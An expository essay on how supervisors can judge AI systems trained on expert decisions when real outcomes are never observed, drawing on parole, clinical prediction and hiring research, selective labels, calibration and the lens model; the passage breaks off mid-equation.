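# Overseeing AI where no one learns the outcome

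## The problem of judging without outcomes

Many professionals make judgments about outcomes they rarely see. A psychiatrist predicts how a patient will fare after discharge, a parole board estimates whether a prisoner would be dangerous if released, and a hiring manager guesses how an applicant would do in the job. Researchers usually score such judgments against what happened later. When nobody learns what happened, they can't score the professionals this way, or an AI system that learned from the professionals' decisions. The people responsible for the system then have to decide how far to trust it without outcomes to check it against.

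This problem already arises in criminal justice. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, describes substantial concern about the tools' transparency, reliability and accountability.

### A model trained on parole decisions

Gardner, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy-Fairness Tradeoff in Parole Decision Predictions*, trained four kinds of statistical model to predict parole decisions in New York State. Their data covered 25,082 refusals and 7,849 grants from hearings between 2012 and 2016. Each record listed the prison or interview site, the crime and its class, the type of interview, the number of crimes charged, and the prisoner's race and sex. They trained the models on 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%. The best model, a random forest (which pools the votes of many decision trees), matched the board's decision in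 77.1% of the test cases.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always answers "no parole" would match the board in about 76.2% of cases. The random forest picked out only 13% of the prisoners whom the board had paroled. The researchers suspect that their data lack some variables that matter in parole decisions.

Suppose, though, that richer data raised the figure to 95%. The model's supervisor, meaning the person or body that must decide whether to trust, correct or withdraw it, would know that the model predicts the board very well. But the board has a different task. Laqueur and Venancio explain in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* that the central question at a California hearing is whether the inmate poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society if released. If the board is wrong about some class of prisoners, a model that copies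 it perfectly will be wrong about them too and still score 100%. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study of 150 cases, applied the same measure to much newer systems, comparing the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the decisions of human judges.

The alternative is to train on what released prisoners went on to do. UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) describes a model of this type, which a UC Davis team fitted to data on 4,168 people released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. It used 91 variables to predict arrest within three years. Unlike the models Gardner and colleagues fitted to the judge's decisions, this one can be checked against what happened after release, although the record is incomplete.

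### The basic terms

An *outcome* is what actually happened, or the fact a judgment was about, such as whether a released prisoner reoffended. *Outcome feedback* means learning the outcome after judging the case. A *cue* is a piece of information available at the time of the judgment, such as a test score or a prior conviction.

*Validity* is how closely judgments track outcomes, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. If a board's risk ratings have zero correlation with later offending, they have no validity, however carefully the board made them. *Reliability* is how far judgments of the same case agree across occasions or judges. Judgments can be highly reliable and still have no validity. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently from the stars to human behavior but whose predictions have no correspondence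 with reality.

Two kinds of error affect a group of judges very differently. *Noise* is error that varies from judge to judge or from day to day. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) lists some likely sources in courts: which judge gets the case, the judge's mood, the time of day, and whether the judge's football team won the night before. Outsiders can't easily see how much noise parole decisions contain. Hong, whose doctoral dissertation analyzes the transcripts of 35,105 California hearings, describes parole boards' decision processes as "poorly documented and largely hidden from public scrutiny". *Shared error* is error that most judges make in the same direction, as when nearly every parole commissioner overestimates the danger posed by some type of prisoner.

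Averaging removes noise and leaves shared error where it was. If every judge's rating is off by a common amount *b*, and each adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, then the average of *n* judges has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If judges share an error of 10 points on a 100-point risk scale and each has separate noise of 20 points, one judge will be off by about 22 points (the square root of 100 + 400). The average of 25 judges will be off by about 11, and adding more judges won't bring the error below 10.

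*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgment proves right. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 prisoners a 20% chance of rearrest, about 20 of them will be rearrested. One prisoner's rearrest neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 20%, so calibration can only be measured over many cases. People tend to be poorly calibrated. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

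A supervisor who never learns the outcomes can still measure reliability and noise by giving the same case to several judges, or to one judge twice. But the supervisor most wants to know validity, shared error and calibration, which are defined by comparison with the truth.

### Five ways feedback fails

Some judgments never receive outcome feedback. For example, a forensic psychiatrist may have to judge what a defendant believed at the moment of a killing. The question has a correct answer, but no later event will reveal it, so even an archive of ten thousand such opinions would contain no outcomes to check them against.

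Feedback can also come too late. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, observe that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A parole commissioner who waited three years for an arrest record would have forgotten what made the case persuasive. A computer does not forget, but anyone who checks a model against three-year outcomes is still checking it on people released at least three years ago, under whatever policing and parole rules applied then.

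Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which outcomes are recorded only where an earlier decision allowed them to occur, as in parole and hiring. Some 76% of the New York decisions were refusals, so there was no release whose outcome could be recorded. Laqueur and Copus explain that this causes trouble because developers fit a model to the people the board released and then apply it to everyone who is eligible. Boards presumably do not choose at random among prisoners who look alike on paper, so a refused prisoner may differ from a released one with a similar record in something the commissioners noticed at the interview but nobody wrote down. Employers likewise never see the work of the applicants they reject.

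The decision can also change the outcome. A psychiatrist judges that a patient is at high risk of suicide and admits him to hospital, and he survives. The entry in his file is the same whether the judgment was right and the treatment worked or he was never in danger. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls these intervention effects and cites earlier work by Coston and colleagues on the problem. A model trained on recorded outcomes systematically underestimates the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help, because in the past those people got help and did well.

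Finally, the recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one people care about. Rearrest stands in for reoffending, a manager's review for job performance, and the cost of medical care for medical need. Laqueur and Copus note that a count of "any arrest" includes arrests for loitering and minor drug possession, and that people in heavily policed areas can end up with artificially high risk scores. Tests on held-out data compare a model's predictions with the proxy or something built from it, so a strong result is not enough to show that the model predicts the real target. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns remain. A parole board that could predict arrests perfectly would still have to worry about whom the police choose to arrest.

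Parole has at least four of these failures. Outcomes come late, are seen only for people who are released, are measured by arrests, and are affected by parole supervision. These failures need different remedies. Waiting helps with the delay but doesn't show what people who were denied parole would have done. Collecting more arrest records gives a more precise estimate of how often people are arrested, which is different from how often they reoffend.

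### Questions with no fact of the matter

All five failures presuppose a fact that someone could in principle learn, but experts also decide questions where it is doubtful that any such fact exists. In most legal contexts, Laqueur and Copus find no plausible outcome that would show whether a judge was right, such as when deciding whether a workplace was a hostile environment, a contract was breached, or a person is entitled to disability benefits. For these cases, they count a decision as an error if most judges would think it is one.

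The collective view of the judges is the standard under that definition, so a model that captures it is measuring the right thing. The definition does not work for predictions, because if every commissioner thinks a man dangerous and he would have lived quietly, every commissioner is wrong. The California parole question combines a factual question about how likely a prisoner is to commit a violent crime with a value judgment about how much likelihood makes the risk "unreasonable". Following up released prisoners will not settle the value judgment. A supervisor needs to separate the two before choosing a test, because agreement among experts is good evidence of their standard but much weaker evidence that a forecast is true.

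The boundary is open to dispute. A lawyer who thinks a contract has one correct reading would say that there is a fact about whether it was breached, but that no one ever gets feedback on it.

### When experience can be trusted

Human experts have long worked with poor feedback, and psychologists disagreed for decades about how much their experience is worth. Klein studied fireground commanders, who often made good decisions at once without comparing options. Kahneman had studied systematic errors in the laboratory, and early in his career he had failed to predict which Israeli army recruits would make good officers. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

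(Kahneman and Klein call a regular environment "high-validity". They mean that stable relationships exist between cues and later events, which is a property of the world. The validity of a judgment is a property of the judge, and a poor judge can have none of it in a very regular world.)

A building about to collapse in a fire probably gives early signs, and so does an infant about to fall ill with an infection. A stock about to rise probably gives none that the public can use, since the price would already reflect them. An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker counts as regular because skill reliably improves the odds, even though good players lose hands. A regular environment does not help someone who has not had the chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters facing a skyscraper fire in which the structural supports have lost their heat shielding.

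Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, classifies learning environments by the feedback they provide. In *kind* environments, people receive accurate and timely feedback. In *wicked* ones, feedback is lacking or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Without feedback he would not have known whether his intuitions were accurate, but the misleading feedback gave him good reason to trust them.

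In parole decisions, the second condition clearly fails for prisoners whom the board refuses. It is hard to say whether the first holds, because one also needs outcomes to find out how regular an environment is. Track records vary widely between professions, broadly according to how well these conditions are met.

The two conditions apply to statistical models as well as to people. A model fits a relationship between cues and a target, so it needs cues that carry information about the target and a record of the target itself. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building an algorithm include a suitable list of variables, a body of similar cases, stable conditions, and "a reliable and measurable criterion", which amounts to outcome feedback. Machines have an advantage on the first condition because they detect weak cues better than people do and apply them consistently, so they can be of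 some use in environments too irregular for human intuition. They have no comparable advantage on the second, and making a model larger does not supply the missing outcomes.

The model trained on parole decisions gets plentiful, immediate and accurate feedback about what the board decided. That is ideal for learning the board's habits, but the model gets no feedback about the danger that prisoners pose.

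### How AI learns from experts

Parole models are simple by current standards, but large language models depend on people in similar ways. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgments are critical at every stage of training a model to behave as people want, and that the limits of human expertise in checking answers are among the main bottlenecks. Expert judgment enters training in three ways.

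The most direct way to train a model without known outcomes is to have it copy experts. Developers collect experts' decisions or written answers and train the model to reproduce them, including the mistakes. This step is known as supervised fine-tuning when the model has already learned from a large body of general text.

With preference ratings, experts compare outputs instead of producing them. A psychiatrist might read two prognoses for the same patient and mark the better one. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The psychiatrist's choice is a reaction to the prognoses and includes no information about what later happened to the patient. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes both copying and preference training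 as inherently limited, since people cannot always provide useful demonstrations or supervision on tasks beyond their expertise.

The third route is a scoring guide, often called a rubric. Experts write down what a good answer should contain and how many points each element earns, and a grader, frequently another AI, applies the guide to thousands of answers. This removes some noise, because every answer is judged by the same criteria, but it does not correct shared errors. If a guide for psychiatric prognosis awards points for treating strong family support as a good sign, and for some disorder it is not, the model earns points for that mistake every time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that preference data and written principles move the problem into the specification, which may itself fail to capture what people intended.

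All three routes reward a model for satisfying experts, but human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise work, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls "fuzzy tasks".

### What agreement with experts can settle

An AI's frequent agreement with experts is weak evidence that it is accurate, even if the experts are usually right. Suppose experts are right in 70 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI gives the same answer as the experts in 80. The AI could be right in as few as 50 cases, if the experts are right every time the two disagree, or as many as 90, if the experts are wrong every time.

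That leaves 20 disagreements. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in each of them. Let *d* be the number in which the AI is right. The experts are right in the other 20 − *d*, and since they are right in 70 cases overall, the two sides must be right together in 50 + *d*. The AI's total is therefore

(50 + d) + d = 50 + 2d.

Nothing in the agreement figure fixes *d*, which can be anything from 0 to 20.

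| Who is right in the 20 disagreements | Both right | Both wrong | Only experts right | Only AI right | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the experts | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Each side half the time | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70% |
| Always the AI | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 90% |

The AI may be no better than a coin toss, or much better than the people who trained it. If experts have accuracy *p* and the AI agrees with them at rate *a*, the AI's accuracy lies between |p + a − 1| and 1 − |p − a|.

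Higher agreement can also mean lower accuracy. A perfect AI would agree with these experts only in the 70 cases they got right. An AI that agrees with them in 80 must share at least 10 of their 30 errors, and one that agrees in all 100 is right in only 70. A developer who keeps training a model to agree with the experts ends up with one that is only as accurate as they are, even if it could have done better.

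An extra assumption can narrow the range. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with human labels, provided that on the cases the humans get wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, the AI in the example would have to be right on more than 15 of the experts' 30 errors, so its accuracy would exceed 80% and it would beat the experts. The proof is sound, but the assumption is a strong one for an AI that learned from these same experts. The AI may well average out their errors if these are random, but when the experts share an error, the training data repeatedly contain the wrong answer.

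Someone needed outcomes to calculate the 70% figure. Without that figure, 80% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

To judge whether the AI decides better than the parole board, a supervisor needs to know who was right when they disagreed, but can follow up only some of those cases. If the board released a prisoner whom the AI would have kept in, the supervisor can eventually check his record, at least for arrests. If the board refused a prisoner whom the AI would have released, his case might have shown the AI to be better, but he stayed in prison, so no one can observe how he would have behaved outside.

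## How experts fare when feedback is weak

Parole commissioners also don't learn from their own experience how the prisoners they refuse would have behaved if released. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of how one-sided feedback like this affects people's confidence. They wanted to explain why experts remained very sure of their predictions when study after study had found that those predictions had low validity, sometimes none at all.

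### How worthless judgment earns a good record

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applicants for 100 places, and half of them are suitable, meaning they would do well in the job without training. The recruiter interviews everyone and believes he can spot the suitable ones, but he does no better than picking at random, so about 50 of his 100 hires are suitable. The company's training then brings 30 of the other 50 up to standard. A year later 80 of the 100 are doing well, and the recruiter sees this as a hit rate of 80%.

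If a share *s* of the hires is suitable and training rescues a share *t* of the rest, the hit rate is

s + (1 − s)t,

which here is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The recruiter's skill affects only *s*. With the same applicants and the same training, recruiters of different ability would get these results:

| How the recruiter picks | Suitable people among the 100 hired | Successes the recruiter sees | Successes among the 100 rejected, had the company hired and trained them |
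|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than chance | 30 | 72 | 88 |
| At random | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| With real skill | 70 | 88 | 72 |
| Perfectly | 100 | 100 | 60 |

Even a recruiter who systematically prefers weaker candidates sees 72% of the people he picks succeed. Anyone who could see the last column would know his judgment was poor, but those figures become visible only on the rare occasions when an institution has to take people it had turned down.

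The successes he sees don't help him much to tell skill from luck. Over 20 hires, random picking should produce about 16 successes and skilled picking between 17 and 18. Chance moves the number by about two in either direction. A conventional statistical test would need about 175 hires to have an 80% chance of telling the skilled recruiter from the random one. He would also have to know that random picking succeeds 80% of the time, which few recruiters can find out.

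Besides training, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, list the base rate and the selection ratio as things that can make a judge look better than he is. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would succeed. If 90% of them would, a recruiter who picks at random will be right 90% of the time. The selection ratio is the share of applicants who are hired, and it matters once the judge has a little skill. Suppose a recruiter's ratings correlate 0.3 with later performance, both follow a bell curve, half the applicants would succeed, and there is no training. If he hires the top half, his hit rate is 1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π, or about 60%. If he hires only the top tenth, it is about 71%. A firm with ten applicants for every place will therefore seem to have better judges than a firm with two, even if their judgment is identical.

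People also tend to be bad at tracking success rates. Einhorn and Hogarth's review describes experiments by Estes in which people remembered how often something had happened, but not out of how many chances. Working out a proportion requires also noticing when the thing didn't happen, which takes more attention and memory. In the 1978 model, confidence depends on the amount of experience and on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. A recruiter who remembers 80 good hires this year and 160 by the next may grow more confident even if his success rate hasn't changed. A parole board could instead lose confidence, since one murder by a released prisoner may weigh more than a hundred releases without incident.

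When experts' decisions affect the outcomes they see, the only sure way to test their judgment is to experiment. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, and when they tip well, his theory seems confirmed. He could test it by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. But if his judgment is accurate, the test costs him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would choose to learn this way even if they understood the problem. To run the equivalent experiment, a parole board would have to release some of the people it considers dangerous.

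This is a mathematical argument that, under a wide range of conditions, people could become confident in their judgment even when it is worthless. To find out whether professionals do, researchers need experiments where they already know the answers.

### Confidence without accuracy

Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave 32 people the case history of a real patient in four installments. Eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. After each installment they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes, and estimated how likely they were to be right. Guessing would give 20%. After the first installment, which held only a few basic facts, they got 26% right and expected to get 33%. After the last, they got 28% right and expected to get 53%. The psychologists were no more accurate than the students.

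The study used only one patient's case, perhaps an unusually puzzling one. But the result is worrying for anyone who collects expert judgments as training data, because experts who have read a long file may be much surer of their labels than experts who have read a short one, without being noticeably more accurate.

Interviews can have a similar effect. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, asked 76 students to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester. The researchers also gave the interviewers the student's previous GPA and told them it was the best single predictor. Most of the interviewers then predicted a second student's GPA from that student's file alone. Predictions from the file had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual grades, compared with 0.31 for predictions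 made after an interview. Using the previous GPA as the prediction each time would have given a correlation of 0.65.

In some of these interviews, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through and followed a rule instead, answering "yes" if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet and "no" otherwise. None of these interviews broke down. On a four-point scale, interviewers who got these random answers rated their ability to infer a lot about the person at 2.85, against 2.72 for those who got honest answers to the same kind of question. They also rated the value of what they had learned slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

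Dana and his coauthors call this "sensemaking". An interviewer can fit nearly any answer into a coherent picture of the person and then ask follow-up questions that support it. They describe a woman who arrived 25 minutes late for an interview because she had been told the wrong time. She thought she was five minutes early, and she got the job partly because she seemed so composed. The panel never asked her anything that would have tested its impression, and it could just as easily have decided that she was arrogant.

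In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews. The researchers then told them that half the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine. In a third experiment, 169 students read a description of the procedure and ranked the kinds of interview they would want in order to make accurate predictions. About 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

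These experiments give stronger evidence that interviews create false confidence than that they make predictions worse. In the second experiment, predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26), so the evidence of harm comes mainly from the first, which had only seven GPAs to predict. The interviewers were also students, not professional recruiters. Still, Dana and colleagues cite reviews of hiring research in which unstructured interviews also predicted job performance poorly and structured ones did somewhat better.

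*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a weak positive correlation, about 0.15, between their confidence and their accuracy. Einhorn and Hogarth report that experiments have found larger payoffs do not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence.

### What years of practice add

More experienced clinicians are only slightly more accurate than less experienced ones. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined studies from 1970 to 1996 covering 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate by 0.12 of a standard deviation. At that difference, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. Research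 from 1997 to 2010, on another 6,685 clinicians, found a similar difference of 0.16.

These averages probably hide some early learning. Most of the studies compared people who all had some training, such as graduate students and licensed psychologists. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988) compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a great deal, and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, one of the largest in the 2009 analysis. Most likely, people learn a lot at first and then level off.

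Another weakness of comparing juniors with seniors is that the two groups may differ in much besides experience, as the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* points out. Following the same people over time is better. A 2016 study by Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, also called *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, did this with 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, using an average of 4.73 years of data on each therapist and almost 18 years on one. It measured patients' improvement on a standard questionnaire. As therapists gained experience, their results became very slightly worse on average, though some therapists improved and fewer patients dropped out early. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on other therapists and found largely no association between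 experience and outcome.

These two studies suggest that a professional can spend years on a task without getting better at it. However, they measure how well therapists treat patients, which is not quite the same as how well therapists predict patients' outcomes.

More informative feedback may help. In *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement*, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues (2016) followed 153 therapists at an agency that tracked every patient's progress and had its staff regularly discuss the cases that were going badly. The therapists' results improved a little each year. The study had no comparison agency, so the discussions, the management or the choice of staff might equally explain the gain.

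A *Systematic review* of clinical experience and quality of care found only one study in which more experienced doctors performed better on every outcome, and it concluded that doctors who have practiced longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. This could be partly because medical advice has changed since older doctors trained. Whatever the cause, a supervisor choosing whose judgments an AI should learn from can't assume that the most senior expert is the most accurate.

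### Experts against simple formulas

An expert's hit rate is hard to judge without something to compare it with. For almost a century, researchers have compared experts with formulas. They give a formula some or all of the facts that the expert has, then check both sets of predictions against what happened. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest such comparison they know of to a study of parole.

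In 1928 the Illinois parole board published work by the sociologist Burgess on 3,000 people released from three state prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, including the crime, sentence, age and number of previous offenses, and counted how many of them experts considered favorable or unfavorable. He weighted the facts equally and did not fit the method to data. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions about the same kind of case, with all 21 facts available to them.

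Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the hit rates of two of the psychiatrists, in a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. When the psychiatrists predicted that a parolee would succeed, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the formula. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the formula. They could also set aside doubtful cases, while the formula had to make a prediction for everyone. Meehl thought it safe to favor the formula. But everyone in the study had been released, so it can't show which method would have been more accurate for prisoners who were refused parole.

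Other early comparisons gave the experts an even greater advantage in information. Sarbin asked college counselors to predict the first-term grades of 162 freshmen. The counselors had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form filled out by the student, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. A clerk put two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. For women, the counselors and the equation did about equally well, with correlations between predicted and actual grades of 0.69 and 0.70. For men, the counselors' correlation was 0.35 and the equation's was 0.45. Meehl treated the overall result as a tie in his book, though Grove and Meehl later described the difference for men as significant.

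Wittman's 1941 study is closer to psychiatric prognosis. She made a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and the psychiatric staff made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier studies. For 343 patients, with outcomes sorted into five grades, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. The staff also met after treatment to decide how well each patient had done, which if anything should have raised the staff's score.

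By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 comparisons of experts' predictions with a formula's, depending on what one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that many reported little about how skilled the clinicians were. He also wanted to know whether some clinicians could consistently beat the formula, or whether the best one in each study was only the luckiest.

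The later literature is much larger. Grove and Meehl summarize an analysis of 136 studies, which included predictions of medical diagnoses, job performance, parole violations and bankruptcies. They counted a difference in accuracy as clear only if it was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. The eight studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a type of problem that should be left to experts.

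The formulas' average advantage is modest, however. The full analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. It also found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, which fits the GPA experiment. *Fifty-Six Years of Accumulated Research on Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and put the gain at 13% in its most rigorous set of studies. Experts kept up with the formula in nearly half the studies, so this literature is not proof that they know nothing.

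Experts may also know more than their predictions show. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, skilled readers of social work cases rated several specific factors from a client's first interview. A crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they didn't agree with one another. They could evidently recognize the relevant facts, but they lost the information when they combined the facts in their heads. This is one reason a model fitted to an expert's own decisions might do better than the expert.

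Burgess's and Wittman's formulas are especially relevant to a supervisor who never learns outcomes, because neither needed its weights fitted to outcomes in the sample. Grove and Meehl report that unweighted sums generally do less well than fitted equations, but these two still outperformed professionals. Burgess and Wittman needed outcomes to discover this, though. All 136 studies also relied on outcomes, so the literature covers only questions whose answers were eventually recorded. Assuming that formulas have the same advantage on questions whose answers are never recorded is an extrapolation.

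Melton gave counselors a formula's predictions of the grades of 543 freshmen and let them adjust the predictions. In passages quoted by Pollock, Meehl reports that the adjusted predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the result was of borderline significance. Counselors who were poor predictors did as well as the good ones once they could consult the formula's table. If this holds more widely, letting experts overrule an AI could make decisions worse, particularly when the experts never learned how their earlier overrides turned out.

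### Predicting suicide and violence

Suicide is rare and hard to predict, and formulas don't overcome either difficulty. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. It found that the usual risk factors, taken one at a time, predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that period.

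This finding concerns the signs that clinicians look for, not the clinicians themselves. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of clinicians' own forecasts. Clinicians had predicted self-harm for about 31% of the patients who went on to harm themselves. Of the patients they predicted would harm themselves, about 22% did.

Statistical models that combine many risk factors rank patients better, but because suicide is rare, few of the patients they flag die by it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients will die by suicide in the next year, and a model flags 80% of those patients and 10% of everyone else. Among 100,000 patients, it will flag 80 who die and 9,990 who do not, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged patients will die. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed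 64 real models and found that, for most of those that predicted deaths, at most 1% of the flagged patients died by suicide.

The same arithmetic limits what a psychiatrist can learn on the job. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who sees 500 patients a year will lose one every two years, on average. That is far too few for him to learn which signs matter, and his own efforts to keep patients safe will have changed some of the outcomes.

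Clinicians are better at predicting violence, which is more common among the patients they see in emergencies. In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) took 357 patients at a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians thought likely to be violent, and matched each with a patient of the same sex and race and similar age who had not raised that concern. For the next six months, they interviewed the patients and people who knew them and checked official records, a method that identifies much more violence than arrests alone.

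Of the patients who had worried the clinicians, 53% were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians' judgments were therefore correct for about 58% of patients, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is a weak basis for detaining someone, but it does show real skill. Because the patients were matched, this skill can't have come just from noticing that a patient was young and male. For women, though, the clinicians' predictions were no better than chance. They presumably didn't know this, since they could have learned it only from a study that followed both the patients who had worried them and those who hadn't.

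### Where experts do well

Field research on skilled professionals supports the case for expert judgment. Klein's work with fireground commanders is the best-known example, and Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used similar methods with nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some of these nurses could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When interviewers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses described a set of signs. Several were not in the nursing literature, and some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

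Nurses are in a good position to learn this. They watch the same babies for hours, and a laboratory result or a visible decline soon shows whether the worry was justified. The main weakness of this research is that it relies on incidents people remember, and a nurse is more likely to remember the baby she saved than the twenty she worried about who turned out to be fine. The research shows that experts can pick up real signs that others have missed, but it doesn't provide a hit rate to compare with those in the formula studies.

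Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues conclude in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that experience with many cases helps doctors recognize patterns quickly and accurately but also has negative effects on their decisions. So it would help to know in advance which judgments experience is likely to improve.

In *Competence in Experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared studies of different professions. Researchers had tended to find real skill in weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, but not in clinical psychologists, parole officers or personnel selectors. He argued that the difference lay largely in the tasks, and listed the features that distinguish the two kinds of task.

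| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | The thing they judge keeps changing |
| They judge objects or physical processes | They judge human behavior |
| Experts agree on what to look at | Experts disagree on what to look at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
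| The task repeats | Each case is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks down into parts | The problem does not break down |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Parole decisions fit the right-hand column in most rows. A livestock judge can look at an animal that stands still and apply criteria that other judges share, while a parole commissioner has to predict what a person will do over several years in places the commissioner has never seen.

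The list can't show how much of the difference is due to feedback, because the features tend to occur together. Weather forecasters get feedback every day, but they also have physical laws, good instruments and computer models to work with. Even if a parole board could learn what every prisoner would have done, it might still predict poorly, because much of what happens after release depends on events that nobody can foresee at the hearing. The evidence on suicide suggests that this worry is serious, since researchers had 50 years of outcomes and the risk factors they studied still predicted little.

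Shanteau's list is useful to a supervisor because most of it can be filled in without knowing any outcomes. It is a rough guide, and it works better for particular judgments than for whole professions, since Shanteau put nurses and physicians in both groups. A psychiatrist who adjusts a sedative and watches the patient for the next hour is doing a task from the left-hand column. When the same psychiatrist writes a five-year prognosis for that patient, most entries for the task are in the right-hand column.

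## What an AI learns from expert decisions

A model trained to reproduce a psychiatrist's five-year prognoses can be more accurate than the psychiatrist, because it can learn his general approach without his lapses. Psychologists worked out the mathematics of this in the 1960s, using simple weighted sums, and much of it still applies to large language models.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A psychiatrist can't see how a patient will fare, only cues such as test scores and past admissions. These cues are related to both the outcome and the psychiatrist's prediction. A researcher with records of both can calculate two weighted sums of the same cues, one chosen to match the outcomes as closely as possible and the other to match the predictions. The sum fitted to the predictions is called a *model of the judge*.

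Neither sum fits perfectly, so each leaves a remainder. The lens model equation uses these pieces to break down the judge's validity:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

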